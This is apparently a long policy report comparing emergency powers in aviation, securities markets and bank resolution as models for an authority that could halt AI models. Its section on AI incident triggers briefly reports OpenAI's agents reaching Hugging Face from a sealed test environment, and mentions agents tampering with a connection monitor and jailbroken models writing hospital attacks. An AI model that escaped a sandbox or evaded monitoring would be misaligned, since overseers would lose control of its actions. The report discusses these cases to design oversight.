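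The five-day review is quick but may not protect certificate holders much. Congress created it in 2000 after the FAA grounded a famous air-show pilot. None of the 24 people who applied in its first six months got their suspension or revocation put on hold, according to AVweb's *The "Hoover Dam"*. Those early cases involved individuals, and a manufacturer with more lawyers and data might do better.

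### The FAA's estimate after the first 737 MAX crash

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing another 157. In both cases, bad data from a single sensor set off MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

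In an emergency directive on 7 November 2018, the FAA reminded pilots how to regain control if the aircraft's trim system ran away, but it left the software unchanged. On 3 December, the agency's engineers estimated that if Boeing never corrected MCAS, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing over 2,900 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports this estimate. The FAA let the MAX keep flying, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more before the second crash.

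The estimate would have looked less alarming over a few months. It assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years, and the FAA expected Boeing to have new software ready by July 2019. If the predicted crashes were spread evenly over that flying, the chance that any of the few hundred aircraft then in service would crash before July was only a few per cent. Aerospace America reports that Steve Dickson, who became FAA administrator in August 2019, told Congress the agency had believed the emergency directive was enough for the time being.

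However, the engineers had assumed that only one pilot in 100 would react wrongly when MCAS misfired. Had they assumed one in ten, the same method would have predicted roughly ten times as many crashes. Boeing had evidence that the assumption was too optimistic. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, compared with the four seconds assumed in FAA guidance, and described the outcome as "catastrophic". The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this result with the FAA.

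### Three days in March 2019

China was the first large country to act after the Ethiopian crash. The table shows the hours from the crash until each authority's order took effect.

| Authority | Time after the crash | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Aviation Administration of China | 28 hours | Both aircraft were new and crashed soon after take-off |
| European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | 61 hours | A similar cause "cannot be excluded" |
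| FAA | 85 hours | New evidence of similarities between the two flights |

Britain, Australia, Singapore and several other countries had also grounded the MAX by 12 March. On 11 March the FAA had told foreign authorities, in its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019), that it did not have the data to draw conclusions or act. On the evening of the 12th it again said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft.

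The FAA already had some raw flight data, but it wasn't detailed enough to compare with the records from Lion Air. According to a 2023 report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, quoted by AVweb, early information about the Ethiopian aircraft's configuration had suggested that MCAS might not be involved. That was reasonable grounds for doubt, since two crashes of a new aircraft can have different causes.

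On the morning of 13 March, Boeing called Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety. Its staff laid the tracks of the two flights over each other to show how similar they were. They also reported that investigators had found a part from the wing flaps in the retracted position. MCAS works only when the flaps are up, so this pointed to the software. Bahrami went straight to the acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, and the FAA announced the grounding at 3pm.

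Some FAA engineers had wanted to act sooner. Wallace, in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation*, reports that engineers in the Seattle office recommended grounding the MAX while investigators worked. One drafted an analysis that put the risk at 13 times the FAA's limit, but nobody finished it or sent it to managers for review. An FAA official said the draft implied a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days, according to an Associated Press story carried by NBC San Diego. On that estimate, the risk of an accident was nearly half a per cent for each day of waiting.

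The inspector general found that the FAA had followed its usual practice, but called its procedures outdated. According to HSToday's summary, the first recommendation was that the agency should write down how it makes urgent decisions such as grounding a fleet. In 2019 the FAA had a formula for calculating risk but no documented process for turning the result into a decision.

Elwell acted without proof that the crashes had the same cause. The emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), refers only to "the possibility of a shared cause". EASA had acted on much the same possibility a day earlier, with less evidence. No MAX crashed during those three days, so the delay damaged only the FAA's reputation. The December decision not to ground the MAX did far more harm, and no other authority grounded it after the Lion Air crash either.

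### The return of the 737 MAX

The FAA's order banned American airlines from flying the MAX anywhere and everyone else from flying it in the United States. Aircraft already in the air could land, and airlines could get permits for flights without passengers, for instance to reach a repair base. The order set out its factual findings, the penalties for disobeying it and how to challenge it in court. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had no comparable findings. But the FAA set no end date and said only that it would lift the order when the emergency was over.

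In November 2018 a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that a software fix might take about six weeks. The grounding lasted 20 months, until 18 November 2020, partly because engineers kept finding other faults. In January 2020 the flight computers on a test aircraft failed to start properly with the new software, and some electrical wires turned out to be too close together.

Before an aircraft could carry passengers again, its operator had to install software that compared two sensors and limited how often MCAS could act. The operator also had to fix the wiring, complete maintenance checks and give its pilots new training, including simulator time. FAA engineers checked that the changes met the rules, a job the agency often leaves to Boeing employees. Europe cleared the aircraft two months later, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

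### The door plug and the 737-9 in 2024

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9, a larger version of the MAX, shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit. Nobody died. The next day, the FAA issued an emergency directive grounding 171 aircraft with the same type of plug.

On 24 January the FAA (2024) approved a procedure for inspecting each grounded aircraft. Mechanics had to check the door plugs and fittings, retighten the fasteners and repair any damage. The first aircraft returned to service two days later, three weeks after the accident.

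This grounding was easier to order and to end than the one in 2019, because everyone could see what had failed and a mechanic could check whether a particular aircraft was safe. The 2019 fault was in the design of MCAS, so every MAX had it and no inspection could clear an aircraft. The FAA may also have wanted to avoid being last again. On the day it approved the inspections, it told Boeing that it would not allow any increase in MAX production, and that restriction lasted long after the aircraft were flying again.

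The FAA still chooses milder measures for some faults. After smoke from damaged engines got into two MAX aircraft in 2023, the agency left the type in service while the manufacturer developed a permanent fix. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* describes a 2026 inspector general's report warning that pilots were still "vulnerable" to the problem, partly because training simulators did not reproduce it properly. The FAA was relying on pilots to cope until the repair was ready, as it had after the Lion Air crash.

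### Why any country can close its own airspace

Under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, the country that certifies a design is its "State of Design", which for Boeing aircraft is the United States. The country where an aircraft is registered must make sure it stays safe to fly. Countries normally accept each other's certificates, so an aircraft does not need a new inspection at every border.

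A country that accepts an aircraft's certificate can still refuse to let the aircraft in. The Convention recognises each country's sovereignty over its airspace, and Article 9 allows a temporary ban on flights in an emergency or for public safety, if the ban treats all foreign aircraft alike. A country can therefore keep out an aircraft type that the State of Design still considers safe. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2019) suspended the MAX even though it named the FAA as the State of Design's authority. A second EASA directive applied to foreign airlines flying to and from the EU.

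The Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (2019) suspended the 737-9 for seven days because neither Boeing nor the United States, the State of Design, had shown how they would keep the aircraft safe. The FAA used the same division of powers when it lifted its own ban. Its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) said the agency could restrict foreign MAX aircraft whose home authorities had not required the American changes or something equally safe.

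Countries that only operate an aircraft type can ground it but usually can't fix it. They depend on the State of Design to get technical information from the manufacturer and approve a correction. China said in its first order that the MAX could return only after China had assurances about its safety. The Air Current's *China's aviation regulator orders grounding of 737 Max* says China was demanding those assurances from Boeing and the FAA.

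### Lessons for an AI regulator

A government reluctant to act against one of its own companies is less dangerous if other governments can act without it. If the United States hesitated to stop an American model, the European Commission could seek its withdrawal from the EU, and Malaysia could block it, although such orders may cause conflict between the governments. The MAX case shows that this protection is incomplete. Foreign authorities relied on the FAA's judgement after the Lion Air crash and broke with it only after a second crash. Foreign regulators may also have their own motives. China was in a trade dispute with the United States in March 2019, and Europe is home to Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, but the evidence justified their orders.

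An AI regulator should also be careful about leaving safety checks to the developer, because it is hard to halt a product quickly without knowing how it works. The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. A 2021 inspector general's report, summarised by HSToday, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

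The FAA had not solved this problem five years later. After the door-plug accident, it considered having an independent third party oversee Boeing's inspections. That October, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production was not effective. Yet a regulator still needs the manufacturer's help, since Boeing supplied the evidence that persuaded Bahrami. An AI agency would likewise need the developer's logs and test results, and enough experts of its own to question them.

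The NTSB has no design approvals of its own to defend, so it can criticise the FAA as well as the manufacturer. In 2025 it blamed the door-plug accident mainly on Boeing's supervision of its factory but also faulted the FAA. A similar body for AI could investigate incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face and ask whether officials had missed warnings. But like the NTSB, it would depend on others to act on its findings. In 2014 the NTSB found that inadequate testing and lax FAA oversight had contributed to a battery fire on another Boeing aircraft, the 787. The FAA certified the MAX three years later, and the House committee found very similar failings in that certification.

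### Where an aircraft differs from a model

In March 2019 the FAA knew that 387 MAX aircraft existed and which 59 operators had them. An airliner needs a runway, trained pilots and permission to enter controlled airspace, so an airline could hardly have flown one in secret. Boeing's customers had to modify their aircraft one at a time, whereas the developer of a hosted model can correct it for all users at once.

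Unlike a grounded aircraft, published model weights can be copied, and no authority has a list of who holds the weights of Tarn's Heron 1. Tarn could publish a safer version, but nobody would have to install it.

Air crashes also leave wreckage and usually flight recorders, and they become public within hours. China could act after 28 hours using little more than the public facts. But someone who uses a jailbroken model to break into a hospital's computers may leave no sign that a model was involved, and officials in other countries might not know there was anything to halt.

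## How financial authorities halt trading and close banks

Financial authorities often have less time than drug or aviation regulators, because frightened customers can empty a bank in a day and share prices can collapse in minutes. In the United States, an automatic rule stops all share trading after a steep fall, and a single agency can suspend trading in one company for up to ten business days. Two boards and a cabinet secretary must agree before the government can take over a large financial company whose failure would endanger the economy.

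### Circuit breakers

A market-wide circuit breaker halts trading in American shares when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls a set percentage below its previous close. The exchanges write the rule, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American securities markets, approves it. The SEC's *Measures to Address Market Volatility* lists thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20%. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes at or after 3:25pm. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

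The 7% threshold halted trading four times in March 2020, as Covid spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) records that on 16 March the index crossed the threshold at 9:30:01am, one second after the market opened and before most of its shares had begun trading. Exchanges began reopening 15 minutes later, and the index finished the day down 12%.

A computer system triggered the halts without anyone having to decide that the fall was serious enough. It received the index every second, compared it with that day's thresholds and alerted the exchanges, which stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities on time. But CME, the main futures exchange, did not receive the automatic message. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading manually about a minute later, after some 4,400 contracts had been traded. Similarly, an automatic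 AI halt could leave a model running if the cloud companies that serve it did not receive the same signal as its developer.

The Working Group, whose members came from exchanges and trading firms, concluded that the halts had calmed the market without harming it. The SEC made the rule permanent in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), but it found the evidence of calming inconclusive. Prices became steadier after trading resumed, but they might have done so without a halt. The exchanges must now take part in regular tests of the system and report to the SEC within six months of any halt.

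The exchanges took more than 20 years to arrive at the present thresholds. They created the first circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in a day, and set the thresholds in points. By October 1997 share prices had risen so much that the 350-point fall needed to stop trading was a drop of only 4.5%. SEC staff found that the market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges then raised the lowest threshold to 10%. In May 2010 the market fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes without triggering a halt. Laws that define frontier models by a fixed amount of computing power could become outdated in the same way.

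Traders who know the threshold for a halt may also rush to sell before it is reached, which pushes prices down faster. An SEC advisory subcommittee saw signs of this "magnet effect" in China. The Working Group found none in March 2020, when the index kept falling after each halt and reached its low at a different level each day. The effect might be stronger for AI models with published weights, because anyone who expected a halt would have a reason to download a copy first.

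### The SEC's ten-day suspensions

Under section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act, the SEC can suspend trading in almost any security for up to ten business days, without first holding a hearing, if it believes the public interest and investor protection require it. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, typical grounds are doubtful information about a company or suspected manipulation of its shares. The SEC gives no warning, partly to protect its investigations and partly to avoid harming a company it decides not to suspend.

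The SEC once got around the ten-day limit by renewing its orders. It suspended trading in Canadian Javelin 37 consecutive times between April 1975 and May 1976 because it suspected that someone was manipulating the shares. A shareholder, Samuel Sloan, challenged the suspensions, and in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) the U.S. Supreme Court held that the SEC could not renew a suspension on the same facts. The Court called even a ten-day suspension without a hearing "an awesome power with a potentially devastating impact". The law requires the SEC to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before it takes longer measures.

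The last suspension had ended two years before that judgment. The justices ruled anyway, because such orders expire before a court can review them and Canadian Javelin was likely to face more. A customer of a suspended AI model could make the same argument if it showed that another order was likely. Legion's abandoned lawsuit over Fable 5 did not test that argument.

A short time limit on one body's power to halt trading may achieve little if another body can continue the halt. By February 2026, the SEC had suspended trading in 14 Asia-based companies in about five months over suspected schemes to inflate their share prices. According to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts* (2026), the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq followed nearly every suspension with its own halt, which had no fixed end. An AI developer could face the same problem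 if an order against its model expired but a cloud company refused to restore the model.

In a market-wide emergency, the SEC can also change or suspend trading rules for up to ten business days, and it can extend the order to a total of 30 calendar days if it finds that the emergency continues. The SEC can close the whole market for up to 90 days only if the President confirms that he or she does not disapprove.

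Days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the SEC (2008) used its emergency power to ban short selling, in which traders sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back more cheaply, in 799 financial companies. The ban took effect on 19 September. The SEC (2008) extended it on 2 October, and it ended on 8 October. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, later said that the costs appeared to outweigh the benefits. The 30-day maximum at least limited how long any harm could last.

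### The European ruling on emergency powers

After the same crisis, the EU gave its securities agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the power to restrict or ban short selling in an emergency. Britain, then a member state, asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul that power. Britain argued that the agency had too much discretion, that the treaties did not let legislators give such powers to an agency, and that the law had the wrong legal basis. An Advocate General, who advises the court's judges, agreed that the legal basis was wrong.

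On 22 January 2014, in Case C-270/12, the court rejected all of Britain's arguments. ESMA could act only if a threat to markets or financial stability crossed borders and national authorities had done nothing or too little about it. It had to consult the EU's systemic risk board and notify national authorities before acting, and its measures lapsed after three months unless it renewed them. The court held that these conditions and judicial review kept ESMA's discretion within lawful limits.

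An EU agency can therefore hold emergency powers if legislators define them closely. The AI Office doesn't depend on the ESMA ruling, because it is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. If the EU moved the power to halt models to an independent AI agency, the law would probably need a more precise trigger than "necessary and appropriate", the test in Article 93 of the AI Act. The ruling would do little to help the Commission defend its interim measures for AI, because it concerned a power that legislators had explicitly given ESMA.

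### The Dodd-Frank liquidation power

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after bankruptcy law had proved poorly suited to the failure of giant financial companies. The act's Orderly Liquidation Authority lets the government put such a company under the control of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and winds up failed banks. *Financial Company Bankruptcies* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, notes that the Treasury Secretary must first find, among other things, that the company's failure would seriously harm financial stability and that no private rescue is available.

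The table follows the procedure in the U.S. Code.

| Step | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Written recommendation | Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board and two-thirds of the FDIC board | None |
| Decision to take over the company | Treasury Secretary, in consultation with the President | None |
| Consent or objection | The company's own board | None stated |
| Ruling, if the company objects | Federal district court in Washington | 24 hours, after which the government wins automatically |
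| Appeal | Federal appeals court in Washington | 30 days to file, while the takeover continues |

When every seat is filled, approval takes five votes on the Federal Reserve's seven-member board and four on the FDIC's five-member board. If the company is mainly a securities broker, the SEC's commissioners vote in place of the FDIC board. If it is an insurer, the director of the Federal Insurance Office must approve instead.

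The company can oppose the takeover at a secret hearing, but the judge considers only whether the Treasury Secretary acted arbitrarily in finding that the company is failing and that it is a financial company. The judge cannot review the finding about danger to the economy, even though that danger is the reason for the procedure. If the Secretary loses, he or she can correct the petition and refile it immediately.

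A company may therefore have one day to answer a case that officials spent weeks preparing. The argument for this speed is that a failing bank loses money and customers by the hour, and that news of the hearing could start a panic. American AI bills also provide for court review, but they don't let the government win automatically after a day. The 24-hour limit applies only to the court, and the law sets no deadline for either board to vote.

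No Treasury Secretary appears to have used this power, so nobody knows whether a court could rule within 24 hours. ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog finds problems with FDIC large bank alternative liquidation program* (2023) reports that the FDIC's inspector general found key elements of the program still unfinished after more than 12 years. GAO says the FDIC has since continued to develop its capabilities. An AI halt power could go unused for just as long, so the agency holding it should rehearse using it, as the exchanges do with circuit breakers.

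### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank was an insured bank, so the government did not use the Dodd-Frank procedure when the bank failed. But the same two boards and the Treasury Secretary had to agree before all its depositors could be protected.

| Eastern time | What happened | Who acted | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 8 March, after 4pm | The bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities | The bank | – |
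| Friday 10 March, by 11:56am | The bank closed | California's financial regulator | Less than 44 hours after the announcement |
| Sunday 12 March, 6:15pm | The government announced protection for all depositors | Treasury Secretary, on the recommendation of the FDIC and Federal Reserve boards | At least 53 hours after the closure |
| Monday 13 March | Depositors regained access to their money | FDIC | The next morning |

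Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, about a quarter of its deposits, within 24 hours. Hewlett (2023), who headed the California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation, told the Senate that the bank ended Thursday with a negative cash balance of about $958 million. On Friday the department closed the bank through its *Order Taking Possession of Property and Business* (2023). California had chartered the bank, so the department could act without a federal vote. It appointed the FDIC to take charge, and the news was public by 11:56am, the timestamp on The Block's *Silicon Valley Bank closed by California regulator* (2023).

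The FDIC normally has to choose the cheapest way to deal with a failed bank, which can leave customers with losses on deposits above the $250,000 insurance limit. To protect all customers, it needed a systemic risk exception. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) explains that Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen granted the exception after the boards recommended it and she consulted the President. The Congressional Research Service (2026) counts six uses, five of them during the 2008–2009 crisis. The Secretary must document each decision and notify Congress within three days, and GAO must review it afterwards.

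Several decision-makers can therefore agree within a weekend. California's earlier halt on withdrawals helped, because it kept more money from leaving the bank during the delay. The FDIC also kept the business running. According to Greenberg Traurig's *The 2023 Banking Contagion* (2023), the agency moved all the deposits and nearly all the assets to a new bank, which it operated while looking for a buyer.

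Officials had been much slower to fix the bank's problems before the crisis, even though they had the power to close it overnight. Hewlett said that state and federal supervisors began raising concerns about its access to cash in 2021 and about its exposure to interest rates in 2022.

### Which design suits an AI incident

One agency with a short deadline is best suited to handle a fast-moving AI incident. If Heron 2, Tarn's invented model from earlier examples, were writing attacks on hospital networks, the danger would continue while two boards arranged a vote. As with Silicon Valley Bank, one authority could stop the immediate harm, and a larger group could then decide what to do next.

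A time limit matters because a single agency may act on weak evidence or for political reasons. If the June order against Anthropic had carried the SEC's limit of ten business days, it would have expired on about 29 June, one day before Lutnick lifted it, so the models would have been offline for almost as long. But Anthropic would have known when the order would end, and under a rule like the one in *Sloan*, Lutnick could not have renewed it on the same facts.

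An automatic rule would need a number that a computer can measure continuously, that the developer cannot easily manipulate, and that rises with the danger. The S&P 500 works well because an outside company calculates it every second and everyone can see it. A count of the dangerous requests that Tarn's own filters detect would not work for a jailbreak, because it could stay low while the attacks multiplied.

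An outside tester could instead send Heron 2 a fixed set of attack requests every hour and measure the share that produced working code. That would show whether known jailbreaks still worked, but it would miss a new one until somebody added it to the set. Regulators also have nothing like the decades of market data that show how rare a 7% fall is, so they would have little basis for choosing a threshold.

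The most promising number is the count of unauthorised connections from a sealed test environment to the outside world. It should always be zero, so a single connection could trigger a network shutoff and pause the agents until a person had investigated. This rule might have stopped OpenAI's agents before they reached Hugging Face in July, provided they could not tamper with the monitor. False alarms would do little harm, because no customers depend on a model inside a test.

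## Choosing the agency

American lawmakers, officials and AI companies have variously proposed that one of several federal departments, a new agency, a state or a court should have the power to halt a model. These candidates can be compared on six points: whether the body sees the evidence early, whether it can judge that evidence, whether it can act within hours, whether it also promotes or buys AI, whether its orders cover internal use and foreign users, and who can correct its mistakes.

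### What the holder of the power needs

According to Rasser, Amazon's chief executive took the findings behind the June 2026 warning about Fable 5 to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, although the Commerce Department employed the government's testers and later issued the order. Other warnings will come from a developer's own staff, a hacked hospital or an intelligence agency tracking foreign hackers. Nobody in government sees all of these first, so the law needs to name one office to receive them.

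That office, or testers it can call on at weekends, must be able to rerun a jailbreak and compare the result with what older models can do. Otherwise officials have to decide which of two companies' accounts to believe. The office also needs one person with the authority to sign an order, and a named deputy for when that person is unavailable.

An agency that promotes an industry may hesitate to stop its best-known product. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress split it up and gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An agency that buys AI models has a different conflict of interest. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a contract dispute, and Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that a California judge found the label was retaliation,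 not a response to a credible threat.

The agency also has to be able to halt a model that a developer is still testing, and to halt its use abroad, since foreign hackers could use a jailbroken model to attack domestic hospitals.

Courts can correct some agencies' mistakes more easily than others', because some statutes limit what a court can examine. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the general law on court review of agency action. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their authority under the statute or violated the Constitution, but it usually can't win just by showing that their decision was unreasonable.

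The table judges existing bodies on the powers they have now.

| Candidate | Sees the evidence early? | Can judge it? | Can act within hours? | Promotes or buys AI? | Reaches internal use and foreign users? | Who can correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Often, through CAISI's voluntary tests | Yes, if developers cooperate | Yes, as in June | Promotes it | Foreign users, on doubtful legal grounds; internal use only by foreign staff | Courts, on narrow grounds under export law |
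| Homeland Security | Yes for cyberattacks, from the victims | Mainly for hacking | Only on civilian agencies' systems | Buys it | No | Courts |
| Intelligence agencies | Yes for foreign misuse | Mainly for hacking | No power to order a developer to stop | Buy it | They can watch foreign users but not halt the model | Congressional committees, mostly in secret |
| Consumer or telecom regulator | Usually late, from complaints | Few specialists | The FTC needs a judge; Malaysia's regulator can block a service itself | Some telecom regulators promote their industry | Weak on both | Courts |
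| New AI agency | If developers must report to it | Once it has hired or inherited staff | If the law allows | No, if the law keeps it out | If the law allows | Courts and the legislature |
| State government | California receives incident reports | Few specialists | Not under current AI laws | Wants the industry's jobs and taxes | Not under current AI laws | Courts; Congress can override it |
| Court, at an agency's request | Only what the parties present | No technical staff | Possibly, with a temporary order | No | If the law allows | A higher court |

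Of these tests, expertise and independence should count for more than an agency's current powers. Congress could fix some gaps in those powers with a sentence in a statute, for example by extending Homeland Security's orders to developers. It can't create a team of experienced testers that way, and an agency used to helping an industry may keep doing so after its legal duties change. On that basis, the strongest candidates are Commerce, because it has CAISI, and a new agency, because it could start without a second mission.

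A country with no frontier developer of its own might choose a different agency. It cannot inspect the servers of a model that runs abroad or supervise how the developer uses the model internally, so its most useful order is often to block domestic access. A telecom regulator that can order a block, with advice from a testing institute, may serve the country better than a new agency whose broad powers would be hard to enforce abroad.

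### Security body or civilian regulator

President Trump's June executive order moved AI oversight towards the security agencies. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

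The force may influence a decision to halt a model, but its announcement gave it no legal power to order one. Its members have only the powers of their own offices. Bessent can use sanctions law, but Clayton coordinates intelligence agencies and has no authority in that job to take a company's product offline. He does know how an agency uses a fast suspension power, because he chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020.

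There is a good case for giving the power to a security agency. Its staff work overnight and already have security clearances, and some of them know more about hacking than any consumer regulator does. They may also have evidence that they cannot share widely. If the NSA learned from an intercepted message that a foreign army was using Heron 2, Tarn's invented model, to attack hospitals, sharing the message widely could expose the source.

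The same secrecy makes mistakes hard to find. Tarn cannot fix a fault that officials won't describe, and the public cannot tell whether they acted on a real danger or a grudge. Judges can examine secret evidence in private, but without the developer's engineers, who may be the only people able to spot an error in a test.

Giving this power to a security agency also raises a broader civil-liberties objection. People use chatbots to read, write and argue, so an official who can switch one off has some power over what they can say. American law has traditionally kept such powers from foreign intelligence agencies. The National Security Act of 1947, which created the CIA, denies it police, subpoena and law-enforcement powers. An order aimed only at attack code would have nothing to do with anyone's opinions, as a defender of the security agencies could point out, but the ruling on the Pentagon's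 label shows how a security power can be used to punish speech.

The government could use intelligence without letting an intelligence agency decide whether to halt a model. It already does this when foreigners want to buy American companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which the Treasury chairs, reviews such deals for security risks. The director of national intelligence gives the committee an analysis of the threat but has no vote. A civilian AI regulator with cleared staff could receive the NSA's evidence in the same way, then order the halt and defend the order in court.

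The intelligence agencies might still hold back their best material. That would be a reason to set a deadline for their analysis and to let the regulator act without it. The regulator can confirm some dangers, such as a jailbreak that anyone can demonstrate, without secret intelligence.

### An existing department or a new agency

Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with its own emergency powers, enough money, safeguards against capture and a way for allied countries to recognise each other's reviews. His main reason is the June order. The government had no trusted process for checking Amazon's claim, so it resorted to export controls and private pressure. He does not assume that Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, and he would apply the same process to OpenAI, Google, xAI, Amazon and Meta.

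Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar case the same month in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if companies design or run them badly. He recommends rules modelled on the FAA's, including the power to block or reverse a release. That power would cover the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic has an obvious interest in those protections, since it would be one of the main companies regulated.

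The most ambitious proposal for a new body is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, outlaw superintelligent AI, and pause advanced AI development. The department would mostly enforce a general ban, which is a different job from deciding whether one model has become too dangerous to leave running. Congress could create such a department without the ban. A cabinet secretary for AI would be easy to hold responsible, but the president could fire the secretary at any time.

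Other lawmakers prefer departments that already exist. The FRONTIER Act would give the power to halt a model to the Commerce Department, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give it to Homeland Security. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose the Energy Department in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. Developers of the most advanced models would have to join a testing programme there and hand over code, weights and training data on request. A company that deployed a model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. However, the bill does not clearly give the Energy Secretary the power to withdraw a model that did badly in testing.

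The Energy Department has advantages as a tester. Its national laboratories have some of the world's fastest computers, and their scientists' decades of classified work on nuclear weapons would help them judge whether a model gives away a dangerous secret. But the department inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's job of promoting nuclear power. It also leads the Genesis Mission, a programme Trump launched in November 2025 to build AI for scientific research with help from private companies.

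Commerce has much the same conflict. In July 2025 Trump told it to set up a programme to promote exports of American AI, so the department that cut foreigners off from Fable 5 also promotes American models abroad. That could make it slow to act and give officials a reason to favour companies that join the export programme.

A new agency could avoid this conflict, but it would take time to build. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took up its powers a year after Congress created it in 2010. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened about three months after President Ford signed the law that created it, because it inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's safety staff. Congress could copy that approach by moving CAISI, with its testers and computers, from the Commerce Department to a new agency that has no duty to promote exports.

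Passing the law may take longer than setting up the agency. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, predicting that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now cooperate. The FRONTIER Act already has sponsors from both parties, so a law that first gives the power to Commerce and sets a date for moving it and CAISI to a separate agency might have the best chance of passing.

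### Would the companies control the regulator?

Opponents argue that the companies would end up running any such agency. Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called Amodei's latest plan "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks who would benefit most from the rules he wants. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan has been received coolly outside Anthropic.

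Critics of the industry share the suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf wants to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. That is an argument for public regulation that the companies don't write, whereas Sacks was criticizing a plan to regulate.

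Anthropic is the only American developer the government has shut down, so it would be odd for the company to seek a halt power only to hurt its rivals. But it could still gain from the rules around that power. Mandatory tests and resident inspectors cost a small developer a larger share of its income than they cost Anthropic. A law could reduce that advantage by exempting small developers from routine testing while letting the agency halt any model that proved dangerous.

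Rasser answers the capture objection by saying that the government already has this problem. He argues that in June one company's unverified claims decided what happened to another company's product, which he calls "the very definition of capture". This is a persuasive criticism of the existing system, but it doesn't show that a new agency would do better, because an agency that regulates a handful of companies will hire from them and depend on their data. Its staff would need a waiting period before they could join a developer, and it would need funding that didn't depend on the companies' goodwill.

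The Cato Institute worries more about arbitrary decisions by officials than about regulatory capture. A law authorizing halts could address its complaints about the current vetting by requiring a published standard, written reasons and a right to appeal. These safeguards would not fully address Cato's fear of retaliation, because an agency with the power to halt a model can still hint that it might use that power.

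Calling the new agency independent may not protect it from the White House. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove commissioners from the FTC and the Consumer Product Safety Commission while they were contesting their dismissals in court. The head of an AI regulator could be removed the same way, so the law should rely more on judges than on protection from dismissal to prevent politically motivated orders.

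### One decider or several

The reviews under the June executive order have no single lead, and the Super Intelligence Force has added another group. The argument for sharing a decision to halt a model is that one official cannot as easily pursue a grudge if others must agree. The arguments for a single decider are that one person can act faster and that Congress would know whom to question if that person did not act.

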